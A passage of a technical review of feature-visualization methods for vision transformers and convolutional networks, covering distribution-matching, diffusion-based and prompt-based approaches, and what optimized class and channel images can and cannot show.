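The derivative with respect to each activation is $\tfrac{2}{3}(z_i - t_i)$. Gradient descent therefore lowers the first and third values and raises the second, and backpropagation turns these adjustments into pixel changes. With 50 references, the program averages their lowest values, then their second-lowest values, and so on, and uses the averages as targets. The full loss sums the errors over channels and layers. Small penalties on the image's total variation and squared norm can remove leftover noise.

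Matching distributions discourages the repetition that earlier methods produce. If a channel typically has the values (1, 0, 0, 0) in the references, an image with the values (1, 1, 1, 1) has a loss of 0.75. An objective that sums the activation over patches would instead give that image four times the score of the references.

Sorting also discards positions, so (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) become identical. Because each channel has its own loss, nothing directly requires a beak to be near an eye. The arrangement of parts can influence the image only through deeper channels that respond to that arrangement. This may explain some of the failures Görgün and colleagues report. Complex scenes such as an ambulance were difficult, a Persian cat lost its local structure, and the images from ViT-L-32 for "scorpion" and "water snake" did not clearly show either animal.

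ViTs pose another complication because their blocks output vectors in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. A rotation that leaves every prediction unchanged would still change each coordinate's distribution. If the method compares these coordinates one by one, its loss depends partly on a choice of axes that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

### Weighting by relevance

The references for an inner unit often share features that do not affect it. A unit that detects animal ears may have top patches full of grass, simply because many animals stand on grass. Matching all activations would then put grass into the image. To prevent this, the method weights each activation by its relevance to the target, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the target's activation and distributes it backwards through the network. In its basic form, an earlier activation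 $a_i$ receives a share of the relevance of each later unit $j$ in proportion to its contribution $a_i w_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Suppose the ear detector's activation is 1.5 times the activation of an edge channel plus 0 times the activation of a grass channel. If the edge channel's activation is 2 and the grass channel's is 3, the detector's activation is 3. All of it is passed back to the edge channel as relevance, so the edge channel's relevance is 3 and the grass channel's is 0. The program matches the products of activation and relevance, which are 2 × 3 = 6 for the edge channel and 3 × 0 = 0 for the grass channel, although the grass channel was more active.

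Görgün and colleagues use these weights by default for inner units but not for logits. When they tried them on the logit for "agaric", a class of mushroom, the weighted image focused on the cap and the colour of the spores, while the unweighted image also showed the stem. They describe the choice as a trade-off between making the image easy for people to understand and staying faithful to the model's reasoning. If LRP is right about this ResNet50, the default image for a class contains parts that contribute little to the logit.

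All the results with relevance weights come from ResNet50. The ViT images cover only class logits, and the paper leaves a version of LRP designed for transformers to future work. The method is therefore untested on a ViT's internal channels.

### Discovering a preference or redrawing the references

When VITAL makes a class image without relevance weights, its loss contains neither the logit nor the class's weight vector $w_c$. Filling the classification head with random numbers would still produce the same ladybug, because the target class enters the optimization only through the human-made labels on the reference photographs. An image made this way therefore cannot be used to detect that the head gives the class an unexpected weight vector.

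The model classifies VITAL's images correctly almost every time, but for ResNet50 this follows nearly automatically from the method. ResNet50's head averages each channel over all positions. When the sorted activations in the last block match the references, the averages match too, so every logit equals its mean over the reference photographs. Matching activations constrains the logits less in a ViT, because the prediction comes from the class token and most of the matched values belong to patch tokens.

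Görgün and colleagues came closer to separating the two possibilities by adding 5, 10 or 20 photographs from outside the class to the references for ResNet50. The network still assigned at least 99.8% of the resulting images to the intended class. But the accuracy of CLIP, a separate model that compares images with text, fell from 66.6% with clean references to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%. The added photographs therefore changed the images' appearance in ways that barely affected ResNet50's decision.

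They also divided the training photographs of three classes into ten clusters each and made an image for every cluster from 50 photographs near its centre. On a two-dimensional map of the network's features, the images spread out over the clusters. The logit and the network were the same for all ten images of a class, so the variety came from the reference photographs. This helps show how the network represents different kinds of dog photographs, for example, but it doesn't show which kind raises the logit most.

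The case that the method discovers what a unit responds to is stronger for inner units, because the unit's own activation selects the patches. But the discovery happens during the search through real images, before optimization begins. The same is true when the method separates the meanings of a channel that responds to unrelated things. Channel 485 in ResNet50, for example, responds to burritos and to dogs' bodies. Clustering its top patches gives two sets of references, and the method makes one image from each. The optimization adds a composite in which relevance weighting has suppressed some of the shared background.

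This is more than copying, because the image can only take on properties that affect the activations the program compares. A control with an untrained network would help show how much the network's learning matters. If a network with random weights produced similarly recognizable ladybugs from the same photographs, their recognizability would be little evidence of what the trained network had learned. *VITAL* reports no such control. Until someone runs one, a class image from this method is best treated as a picture of how the network represents typical photographs of the class, not as evidence of what most increases the class's logit.

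### Tilting the distribution of natural images

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep the target's activation in the objective and use the natural images as a whole in place of a hand-picked reference set. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ among natural images, and let $s(x)$ be the activation of the chosen unit. They define the explanation of the unit as a new distribution over images:

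$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[e^{\beta s(x)}\big]$$

Images that activate the unit become more common, and images that are impossible under $p$ stay impossible. With $\beta = 0$, this is the distribution of natural images. Larger values of $\beta$ tilt it further towards high activations.

For example, suppose 81% of natural images give a unit an activation of 0, 18% give it 1, and 1% give it 2, so the mean is 0.2. With $e^\beta = 9$, the three weights become 0.81, 0.18 × 9 = 1.62 and 0.01 × 81 = 0.81. Dividing by their sum, 3.24, gives shares of 25%, 50% and 25%, which raises the mean activation to 1.

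The formula has this shape because no other distribution reaches the same mean activation with a smaller change to $p$. Zhou and colleagues measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under $q$ of $\log\big(q(x)/p(x)\big)$, which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For any distribution $q$, substituting the formula for $q_\beta$ gives

$$0 \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) \;=\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_q[s] + \log Z(\beta)$$

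If $q$ has a mean activation of at least $m$, then $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \ge \beta m - \log Z(\beta)$. When $\beta$ is chosen so that $q_\beta$ has a mean of exactly $m$, $q_\beta$ attains this bound, so no other such $q$ has a smaller divergence from $p$.

A simpler method is a cutoff that keeps only images with an activation of at least 1. In the example, the cutoff gives a mean activation of about 1.05 and a divergence of 1.66, while a tilted distribution with the same mean has a divergence of 1.14. The tilt favours the most strongly activating images but keeps some of the weakly activating ones, all of which the cutoff removes.

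Regularized ascent fits the same framework, because maximizing $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$ finds the peak of a distribution proportional to $e^{a(x) - \lambda R(x)}$, with the regularizer in place of $\log p(x)$. Zhou and colleagues object that the regularizer is a crude substitute for natural images and that a single peak may be atypical of the distribution.

Sampling images at different activation strengths can also reveal changes that a single image at the highest activation would miss. For one feature, images with low activation showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court. At higher activations, a tennis ball appeared consistently, while the surroundings varied more. The highest-activation image alone would have suggested a ball detector and hidden the link to courts.

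### Sampling with a diffusion model

Nobody can write down the distribution of natural images, so EnergyDPS, the sampler that Zhou and colleagues propose, takes a diffusion model as an approximation. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. To generate one, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps. EnergyDPS adds a push towards higher activation:

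```
1  x  <- pure noise
2  for each noise level, from highest to lowest:
3      x0 <- the diffusion model's estimate of the clean image behind x
4      g  <- gradient of s(x0) with respect to x
5      x  <- ordinary denoising step, computed from x and x0
6      x  <- x + step size * beta * g
7  return x
```

In line 4, the vision model receives the clean estimate $\hat{x}_0$ because it was trained on photographs, and its activations for heavy noise might mean little. Neither network needs further training, and changing the target only requires changing $s$.

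The procedure only approximates the tilted distribution. At each noise level, exact sampling would need to add the gradient on the left, and EnergyDPS uses the one on the right:

$$\nabla_x \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta s(x_0)} \,\big|\, x\big] \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \beta\, \nabla_x\, s(\hat{x}_0)$$

The exact term averages over all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one. Early in the process these images differ widely, so their single best estimate is a blur. A unit that responds to fine stripes may not activate on the blur even if half of the possible images contain stripes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they give up exactness so the method works for any differentiable score. In their experiments they also switched off the push whenever the activation exceeded a cap. The proof of the smallest change therefore applies to the ideal distribution and not strictly to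 the images they show.

Zhou and colleagues tested the sampler on a model from DINOv3, a family of vision models trained without labels. They call the model "ResNeXt Large", which is probably a slip for "ConvNeXt Large". *DINOv3* (2025) describes no ResNeXt in the family. The smaller models, which were trained to imitate a ViT with 7 billion parameters, are either ViTs or ConvNeXts, and *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) lists ConvNeXt-Large as one of four ConvNeXt sizes. The activations they report, 768 channels on a 16 by 16 grid for an image 256 pixels wide, also fit the third stage of ConvNeXt-Large.

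Both of these architectures are convolutional, so the experiments don't provide direct evidence about transformers. The ConvNeXt's features may resemble those of its ViT teacher, but Zhou and colleagues did not examine this. Their main targets were features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, rather than ordinary channels. For these features, raters saw a shared concept more clearly in the EnergyDPS images than in the MACO images. For individual neurons, EnergyDPS images of the same unit often had less in common. The sampler needs only gradients, so it should run on a ViT, but how well it would work for the hidden channels of a feed-forward layer is an open question.

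### Optimizing a prompt

Another way to use a diffusion model is to search for a text prompt. DiffExplainer, the method of Pennisi and colleagues, builds on a text-to-image model $G(\epsilon, t)$, which produces an image from random noise $\epsilon$ and a prompt $t$. Some of the prompt can be fixed, for example "the shape of". The rest consists of free vectors, called soft tokens, that take the place of words but need not correspond to any. Gradient ascent adjusts these vectors:

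$$t^{*} = \arg\max_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\log p_c(G(\epsilon,t))\big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad t^{*} = \arg\max_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[a(G(\epsilon,t))\big]$$

The left version is for a class and the right one is for a hidden unit. Each optimization step draws new noise, because a prompt tuned to one noise pattern would not work with others. The gradient has to pass through the whole generation process, so Pennisi and colleagues use a fast diffusion model that needs fewer than ten steps.

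The class objective uses the log-probability rather than the logit. This keeps optimization from stalling when the class probability is low, but parts of an image may still appear only because they lower competing logits.

When DiffExplainer was applied to a ResNet-50 trained to be robust, the images for "padlock" contained a wood pattern and no padlock. A text-to-image model would normally associate that word with the object, so the prior probably didn't cause its absence. More likely, the network had learned to use wood as a cue. An image that contradicts the prior in this way is stronger evidence about the classifier than a realistic padlock, which the prior could have supplied.

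DEXTER, a 2025 method from an overlapping team, searches for a prompt made of actual words. Zhou and colleagues argue that prompts in general suit class logits better than inner features. A class usually has a name, and text-to-image models have learned what many names look like. An inner feature may respond to a texture, to part of a shape or to several things at once, and there may be no phrase for it. They support this with an inequality. Let $p$ now be the diffusion model's own distribution, and let $q$ be the distribution of images from any prompt that reaches a mean activation of at least $m$. Then

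$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\|\,p) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)$$

The last term is the loss from searching only among prompts. The inequality holds for any restricted family of distributions, however, and the loss is zero if some prompt produces $q_\beta$. The size of the loss for inner features therefore has to be measured.

On one feature, the best DEXTER image that Zhou and colleagues obtained reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer's soft prompts did much better. Their mean activation over 100 random features was 15.3, against 16.2 for EnergyDPS and 16.5 for MACO, so prompts were able to activate inner features. DiffExplainer's images often differed in content from the dataset examples, but the comparison with EnergyDPS is hard to interpret because the two methods used different diffusion models. DiffExplainer used Stable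 Diffusion, a general text-to-image model, while EnergyDPS used one trained on ImageNet, the source of the dataset examples.

### Separating the model's part from the prior's

A high activation does not establish that the unit responds to the objects visible in the image. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a second objective to EnergyDPS, the CLIP similarity between the image and a description of a great white shark. Across four images, the similarity score rose from 4 to 41 and the content changed drastically, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. When they instead rewarded pixel-by-pixel similarity to a fixed reference picture, the samples came to resemble the picture and the activation again stayed about the same. Both experiments confirm that very different images can activate a unit about equally strongly. In ordinary use, without the second objective,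 the prior determines which of these images is generated. Neither experiment tests VITAL, whose references act through the model's own activations.

Changing the prior is one way to detect its influence. Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained on 70,000 photographs of faces. One automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another hardly changed (6.78 against 6.74). They conclude that an explanation holds only relative to the prior used to produce it. Comparing the content of the two sets of images would be more informative than comparing their quality scores, because a pattern that appears under both priors is more likely to come from the vision model.

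A researcher can also turn off the push by setting $\beta = 0$, which shows what the diffusion model produces on its own. If the researcher reuses the same random numbers and increases $\beta$, the differences between the images are due to the target, directly or through the prior's reaction to the push. For one feature, Zhou and colleagues found that sets of samples moved steadily further from the unguided ones as the mean activation rose from 6 to 16. This confirms that the vision model influences the result, but it doesn't show which model a given detail came from. To test a particular detail, such as the leaf under the ladybug, the researcher can paint it out and check whether the activation falls.

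These checks cannot recover something that the prior kept out of the image, such as a faint watermark that the diffusion model treats as noise. Zhou and colleagues likewise warn that a natural-image prior can miss unnatural evidence that the model being studied uses. To find such evidence, a researcher would have to use a weaker prior and accept less recognizable images.

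## What images optimized for a class logit show

Images optimized for a ViT's class logits usually contain colours, textures or parts that people associate with the class. Each image shows that one particular input receives a high logit. Any broader conclusion, such as that the model recognizes the class by the parts visible in the image, needs further evidence.

### What researchers saw

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (*Plug-In Inversion*, 2022) made what they believed to be the first successful class images from ViTs. They minimized the cross-entropy, $-\log p_c$, so features that lower competing logits could also appear in the images. They used the same settings for every network to make "volcano" images from convolutional networks, ViTs and networks that use neither convolution nor attention. All the images had distinguishable content, and each type of architecture produced its own visual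 style. The program optimizes a small square first, then repeatedly enlarges it and surrounds it with fresh noise, so the object's central position is not evidence about the models.

Fel and colleagues used MACO to make logit images for a standard ViT and for FlexiViT, a variant that accepts patches of different sizes. They compared these with images from ResNet50 and observed that the images became more abstract as the models became more complex, although they don't define complexity.

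Zhu and Cangelosi compared ViT-B/16 with the convolutional networks MobileNet, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2. Images from all four models showed red and black spots for "ladybug", orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly" and yellow-green clusters for "pineapple". MobileNet's images repeated small motifs, and ResNet50V2's had sharply separated shapes. The ViT's images were more abstract and diffuse, without clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to the ViT's use of global attention instead of local filters.

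Zhu and Cangelosi's comparison cannot isolate the effect of attention, because ViT-B/16 has about 86 million parameters and the other networks have between 4 and 26 million. They note that larger models tended to give more abstract images. They add that optimization becomes harder as models grow, so the ascent may have made less progress on the ViT. They also judged the images by eye, using a small number of classes.

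Images from another ViT-B/16 suggest that architecture alone doesn't explain the diffuse look. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) optimized images to maximize the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and a text prompt. This similarity plays the role of a logit when CLIP classifies images by class name. Most of their images came from a ViT-B/16, and they found its portraits of famous actors, optimized from the actors' names, completely recognizable. They suspect that the amount of training data matters. Versions of CLIP with a ResNet50 gave poor images after training on 12 or 15 million captioned pictures, and better ones after training on 400 million. Their optimization procedure also differed from Zhu and Cangelosi's, so model size, training data and optimization settings could all contribute to the diffuse look. A fairer test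 would compare ViTs and convolutional networks of equal size, trained on the same data, with settings tuned for each.

Zhu and Cangelosi also conclude that the logits capture the global structure of a class, not just local texture. The images support this only weakly, because spots and yellow-green clusters are local textures. To test it, a researcher could cut an optimized image into squares, shuffle them and measure the logit again. A large drop in the logit would mean that the arrangement matters.

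### Phantom objects and hue

Fel and colleagues noticed what they call "phantom objects" in some of their ViT images. They interpret these as a sign of hue invariance, meaning that the model's response stays the same when the hues in an image change. They attribute this invariance to data augmentation, the practice of randomly altering training photographs while keeping their labels.

The explanation is plausible. If a model trains on a red ladybug and on a copy recoloured green, both with the label "ladybug", it learns to give them similar logits. Let $h_\theta$ be the operation that rotates every hue in an image by an angle $\theta$. Perfect invariance means that $s_c(h_\theta(x)) = s_c(x)$ for every angle, and differentiating at $\theta = 0$ gives

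$$\nabla_x s_c(x) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial h_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}\right|_{\theta=0} = 0$$

The gradient then has no component in the direction that rotates the hues of the whole image. Gradient ascent on the logit therefore doesn't push ladybugs towards red, and the final hues depend on the random start and the method's other constraints. An object with a recognizable outline and the wrong colours could well look like a phantom.

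MACO itself could also produce such shapes. Its fixed magnitudes force filler into the image, and some of that filler may form faint, partial objects. If the program chooses the phases of the red, green and blue channels separately, the same outline may land in a slightly different place in each, leaving coloured ghosts. *Plug-In Inversion* attributes the unnatural colours in its images to ColorShift, the random recolouring applied during optimization. Fel and colleagues did not use ColorShift in MACO, but its effect is a reason not to treat odd colours as direct evidence about the model.

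Zhu and Cangelosi's images are evidence against complete hue invariance, at least for their ViT-B/16. If the model were fully invariant, optimizing its logits would not favour red for ladybugs, orange for monarch butterflies and yellow-green for pineapples. The model may still be partially invariant, and the ViTs in the two studies may have been trained differently.

Three experiments would help settle the matter:

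- **Recoloured photographs.** Rotate the hues of real photographs and measure the logit of the correct class. If a ladybug's logit falls from 12 to 7 when the insect turns green, the model is not hue-invariant, even if "ladybug" remains its top prediction.
- **Repeated optimization.** Make many images for one logit from different random starts. Under strong invariance, the object's hue should vary widely between them.
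- **Controlled training.** Train two ViTs that differ only in whether the augmentation changes hues, then compare their responses to recoloured photographs and their optimized images.

Only controlled training can establish that augmentation is the cause. Fel and colleagues mention the augmentation typically used for such models but do not identify which operation is responsible. Random changes in brightness alone, for example, would not teach a model to ignore hue.

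### Objects with their surroundings

An image optimized for a class logit sometimes contains things that are not part of the named object. The best-known example comes from a convolutional network at Google. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) optimized images for "dumbbell" and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They concluded that the network had failed to separate the object from the person lifting it, and suggested that perhaps none of its training photographs showed a dumbbell without an arm. This suggestion is tentative, because they did not report counting arms in the training photographs or testing the network on photographs of dumbbells alone.

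If most dumbbell photographs in the training data include an arm, the network can lower its training loss if arm features raise the dumbbell logit. Gradient ascent on that logit then adds arms as well as dumbbells. Arms in the optimized image are therefore a good reason to suspect that the logit depends on context.

Images optimized from ViTs can also include an object's usual surroundings. In *Sparse Model Inversion*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2024) found a garden behind a sunflower, and mountains and a lake behind a bird. They attribute these backgrounds to spurious correlations, which are statistical links between objects and their surroundings that the model learned from its training data.

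Hu and colleagues also found that much of a class image can be nearly irrelevant to its score, so such a background may not matter. They divided the patches into foreground and background according to the class token's attention weights in the last layer. The background patches lowered the cross-entropy only from 10.78 to 10.69, which left the class's probability at about 0.002%. The foreground patches lowered it to 0.12, a probability of about 89%. These results don't settle whether the lake mattered, however. A lake patch with a high attention weight would count as foreground, and a lake might raise the score only when a bird is also present.

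The context in these images can also include the kind of person shown. Kazemi and colleagues used CLIP's ViT-B/16 to make 100 images for the prompt "A successful student in university", each from a different starting point. A second CLIP model, used to classify the images as "man" or "woman", labelled 98 of them "man". For a nurse in a pediatric ward, it labelled all 100 "woman". With "male" or "female" added to these prompts, every label matched the added word, so the second model was not labelling images by setting or occupation alone.

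The 98% does not measure the strength of the association. If the best images of male students reached a similarity of 0.40 with the prompt and the best images of female students reached 0.39, ascent could end at a man from almost every start, even though the model scores the two nearly equally. Kazemi and colleagues also caution that biases found by using CLIP to generate images may not appear when people use it in other ways.

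Tests on real photographs also suggest caution about inferring that ViTs rely on context. In their study of ViT channels, Ghiasi and colleagues found that ViTs predicted the class from the background alone much better than convolutional networks did. But in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) found that ViTs with enough pre-training were more robust than convolutional networks on three benchmarks with misleading correlations. These findings are compatible, because a model may use the background when it has nothing else but give it little weight when the object is visible.

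### One image that suffices

We can reduce the dumbbell case to two quantities between 0 and 1, where $d$ is how clearly an image shows a dumbbell and $a$ is how clearly it shows an arm. The table gives three invented formulas for the dumbbell logit.

| Dumbbell logit | Dumbbell alone | Arm alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6d + 2a$ | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| $2d + 6a$ | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| $8da$ | 0 | 0 | 8 |

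All three logits are highest when $d = a = 1$, so all three models could produce the same optimized image, a dumbbell with an arm. Suppose the highest competing logit is always 5. The model in the first row correctly classifies a dumbbell lying on the floor. The model in the second row misses that dumbbell and classifies a bare arm as one. The model in the third row predicts "dumbbell" only when both the dumbbell and the arm are present. A researcher cannot tell from the optimized image which model produced it.

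The image shows that this combination of pixels is sufficient for a logit of 8. This is true of the image as a whole, and some of the things visible in it may contribute little. Removing the arm and measuring the logit again would distinguish the first row, where the logit falls to 6, from the second, where it falls to 2.

A feature is necessary if every input with a high logit contains it. Over all possible images, hardly any recognizable feature is necessary, because plain gradient ascent reaches high logits with images that look like noise. Fel and colleagues measured a milder form of this effect on FlexiViT. MACO images without the transparency map had an average logit of 5.05. Removing the random crops raised it to 8.18, and also removing the added noise raised it to 11.7, but the images became less natural. The recognizable images in published work therefore have logits far below the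 highest achievable. It is more useful to know whether a feature is necessary among natural photographs, but this cannot be determined from an optimized image.

The image also doesn't show how much a feature contributes to ordinary predictions, because that depends on how often the feature occurs as well as on its effect. Suppose that arms add 6 to the logit but appear in 1% of a set of dumbbell photographs, while visible handles add 2 and appear in 90%. Averaged over the set, arms contribute 0.06 and handles 1.8, even though arms have the larger effect where they appear. Fel and colleagues' claim that logit images give insight into "the features that contribute the most to a class prediction" is therefore stronger than the optimization alone can support.

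### Several starting points

Running gradient ascent from several random starts can show that different kinds of images produce a high logit for the same class. If one run produces a dumbbell with an arm and another produces a dumbbell alone with an equally high logit, the arm is not necessary for a logit that high.

Arms in every image would be weaker evidence, because the ascent might reach images with arms more easily even if equally good images without them exist. If 10% of starts lead to an image without an arm, the probability that ten independent runs all produce arms is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. With 100 runs it falls to about 0.00003. But even 100 runs sample only the peaks that one method tends to reach, and they all share the same regularizer. Different starts cannot reveal a watermark that MACO's magnitude constraint suppresses every time.

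A researcher can search for alternatives more directly by optimizing several images together and penalizing similarity between them:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\; \sum_i s_c(x_i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sim}(x_i, x_j)$$

This may produce an image of a dumbbell without an arm, which independent runs would rarely find. If $\lambda$ is too large, though, the images will differ in ways unrelated to the class. It is useful to compare the images' logits, because a new version with a much lower logit than the others may reflect the penalty more than the model.

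A variant tests whether the logit depends on one suspected feature, such as an arm in images optimized for "dumbbell". The researcher maximizes the dumbbell logit while penalizing the response of a separate arm detector. If the logit stays high and people see no arm in the result, the model doesn't need an arm to produce a high dumbbell logit. People need to inspect the image because the optimization may fool the detector without removing the arm.

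### The difference between two logits

Even a complete collection of high-logit images would not tell a researcher how the model separates a dumbbell from a barbell. Metal weights and arms may raise both logits. Maximizing the difference between the logits of classes $a$ and $b$ removes what they share:

$$s_a - s_b = (w_a - w_b)\cdot \mathrm{LN}(r^{\mathrm{cls}}_{12}) + (b_a - b_b)$$

The difference equals $\log(p_a/p_b)$, the log-odds of one class against the other, and depends on the final class token only through the direction $w_a - w_b$. Suppose the dumbbell logit is $5m + 2a + 2h$ and the barbell logit is $5m + 2a - h$, where $m$ stands for metal weights, $a$ for an arm and $h$ for a short handle. The difference is $3h$, so an image optimized for it would emphasize the short handle, and adding an arm would not increase the difference.

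Even if the arm were missing, the model could still use arms to distinguish dumbbells from saucepans. Each logit difference compares only one pair of classes, so it makes sense to choose rivals that the model confuses with the target.

The difference also has a weakness in common with the probability, because it can rise when the rival's logit falls. An image with logits of 1 for "dumbbell" and −9 for "barbell" has a difference of 10, while one with logits of 9 and 3 has a difference of only 6. The first image may contain little of either object. One remedy is to give the rival a smaller weight:

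$$s_a - \mu s_b = (1-\mu)\,s_a + \mu\,(s_a - s_b), \qquad 0 < \mu < 1$$

With $\mu = 0.5$, the first image scores 5.5 and the second, which has strong evidence for a dumbbell, now scores higher at 7.5. Larger values of $\mu$ put more emphasis on what separates the classes.

The cross-entropy loss in *Plug-In Inversion* already combines the differences between the target logit and each rival logit, because the softmax gradient weights each rival by its current probability. If an unfinished image has a probability of 60% for the target "dumbbell", 35% for "barbell" and 5% for all other classes together, the difference from "barbell" has seven times the weight of all the other differences combined. These weights change during optimization, so one cannot tell from the finished image which rival a given detail helped to suppress. With a single fixed rival, the researcher at least knows which two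 classes are being compared.

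## What images optimized for channels in different blocks show

Unlike a class logit, a channel inside a block has no label that a researcher can compare with its optimized image. The image is often the first clue to what the channel responds to, and its usefulness depends on which of the block's internal values the optimization increases.

### Choosing a unit inside a block

Ghiasi and colleagues optimized images for several kinds of unit in the same way, by maximizing the unit's activation summed over the patches, $\sum_p A_{l,p,i}(x)$. The hidden channels of the feed-forward layers gave by far the most readable images. The images for queries, keys and values were so noisy that early and deep blocks were indistinguishable. Coordinates of the residual-stream vectors that enter the attention layers gave roughly meaningful images in early blocks and confusing ones in deeper blocks.

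Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the difference to a shortage of coordinates. If ViT-B/16 represents many more than 768 features, a vector with 768 coordinates has to store several features in each coordinate, and an image that maximizes one coordinate mixes them. Deeper blocks represent more features, which would explain why their images are worse. The researchers suggest that the network uses the additional channels in the 3,072-channel hidden layer to keep features relatively separate.

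Another possible explanation concerns the axes rather than their number. An attention head uses its queries and keys only through dot products. If a matrix $R$ rotates both, then

$$(qR)(kR)^{\top} = q\,R R^{\top} k^{\top} = q k^{\top}$$

Applying the same rotation to the queries and keys leaves every attention weight unchanged, although each query coordinate now represents something else. The values can also be rotated, because the layer's output projection can undo the rotation. As in the residual stream, a single coordinate therefore need not have a specific meaning, even if there are enough coordinates for every feature to have its own.

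| Unit in ViT-B/16 | Number per block | Could a rotation leave predictions unchanged? | Range of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual coordinate | 768 | yes, leaving normalization aside | both signs |
| Query, key or value coordinate | 768 of each | yes, within each head | both signs |
| Feed-forward hidden channel | 3,072 | no | above about −0.17 |

DeiT-tiny, a small ViT that Ghiasi and colleagues also visualized, helps to separate the two explanations, too few coordinates and arbitrary axes. It has 192 coordinates per token and therefore 4 × 192 = 768 hidden channels, as many as ViT-B/16 has query coordinates. Its feed-forward images appear in a gallery meant to show that the method works across models. If they are readable, 768 coordinates are not inherently too few. But a smaller model may also store fewer features, so this comparison is not decisive. A better test would keep the queries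 of ViT-B/16 and change the axes. The matrix $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, which determines the dot products, stays the same when queries and keys are rotated together, so its singular vectors give directions that do not depend on the arbitrary axes. If images for those directions were readable, the axes would have been the obstacle.

A hidden channel can respond strongly only by becoming large and positive, but a residual or query coordinate can also become strongly negative. Maximizing such a coordinate covers only half of its range, so a second image that minimizes it is needed to cover the other half.

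Researchers studying attention can avoid the problem of axes by optimizing images for the dot products directly. In *Explainability Perspectives on a Vision Transformer*, Marx, Kim and colleagues (2024) adapted activation maximization to attention scores, which measure how strongly one token attends to another. They found that both attention heads and neurons respond to more complex patterns in deeper layers, but caution against relying on any single explanation method.

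Ghiasi and colleagues also note that images for the same coordinate can look alike in different layers, because skip connections carry each token's vector forward. Suppose residual coordinate 200 is 5 for some patch after block 4, and block 5 adds 0.5. Most of the resulting 5.5 comes from before block 5, so similar images at the two depths would not show that both blocks compute the same feature. Skip connections do not link hidden channels in this way, so channel 200 in block 4 has only its index in common with channel 200 in block 5.

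### From textures to objects

In convolutional networks, early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, and deeper layers respond to parts and then whole objects. Ghiasi and colleagues report the same order in ViTs. In ViT-B/32, their main example, images optimized for early feed-forward layers showed edges and textures, and those for later layers showed more specialized parts of scenes and finally concrete objects. They also visualized channels in 38 models, including DeiT, Swin, PiT, CoaT, ConViT and Twins variants. Some of these, such as Swin and PiT, merge neighbouring tokens as depth increases, much as a convolutional network shrinks its grid, so a similar progression in them would be weaker evidence about plain ViTs.

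Zhu and Cangelosi describe a similar trend in layers 1 to 5 of ViT-B/16. Layers 1 and 2 gave fine, repeated dots, lines and stripes, some resembling fabric. Layers 3 and 4 gave more structured groupings, and layer 5 gave complex patterns extending across the image. Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that ViTs form holistic representations earlier than convolutional networks do.

That conclusion is uncertain because the units studied are probably coordinates of the residual stream. If such coordinates mix more features as depth increases, the images could become more complex because one coordinate responds to more unrelated things, rather than to something more abstract. Images from the first five of 12 blocks also cannot show where objects first appear.

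Fel and colleagues used MACO on channels in blocks 1, 2, 6 and 10 of FlexiViT, and on several blocks of a standard ViT. They present the images as a way to see what each block is sensitive to, but do not describe a trend in words or specify which activations in each block they maximized. The images therefore provide more examples to inspect, but do not independently measure the progression.

All this evidence comes from people looking at selected images. A gallery of 20 channels would cover 0.65% of the 3,072 hidden channels in one block of ViT-B/16, and a researcher who picks the most recognizable ones could make deep layers look more object-like than they are. A fairer test would draw channels at random from each block and ask raters who do not know the block to sort the images into textures, parts, objects and unreadable images. The unreadable category matters because, if half of the deep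 channels fell into it, the claim that deep channels respond to objects would describe only channels with readable images.

If the progression holds up in such a test, it would be more informative for ViTs than for convolutional networks. A unit in the first layer of a convolutional network receives only a few neighbouring pixels, so it cannot respond to a whole object. In a ViT, every token can receive information from the entire image in the first attention layer. The architecture therefore doesn't force early channels to be local, although one block may still do too little computation to recognize an object.

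In *Vision Transformer Visualization*, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022) argue that rich detail is present even earlier, in the filters that turn patches into tokens. Each filter has 16 × 16 × 3 weights. To visualize a filter, they multiply its weights by the corresponding pixel values in each patch of a photograph, then arrange the products in the photograph's shape. Filter 714 highlighted elephants and fishes, and filter 732 highlighted dogs and cats. They conclude that these large filters can respond to several types of object, whereas the small filters in a convolutional network's first layer can detect only edges or lines.

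Activation maximization gives a different picture of these filters, and here no gradient ascent is necessary. For a linear filter $f$ and a patch $x$ of fixed norm,

$$f \cdot x \;\le\; \|f\|\,\|x\|$$

with equality when $x$ is a positive multiple of $f$. The optimized patch is the filter itself, a pattern 16 pixels wide, and an elephant in a photograph usually spans many such patches. The product images still contain the photograph's pixels, so a viewer can recognize the elephant wherever the weights are not close to zero. Filter 714 may simply respond to a colour or texture that elephants and some fishes share.

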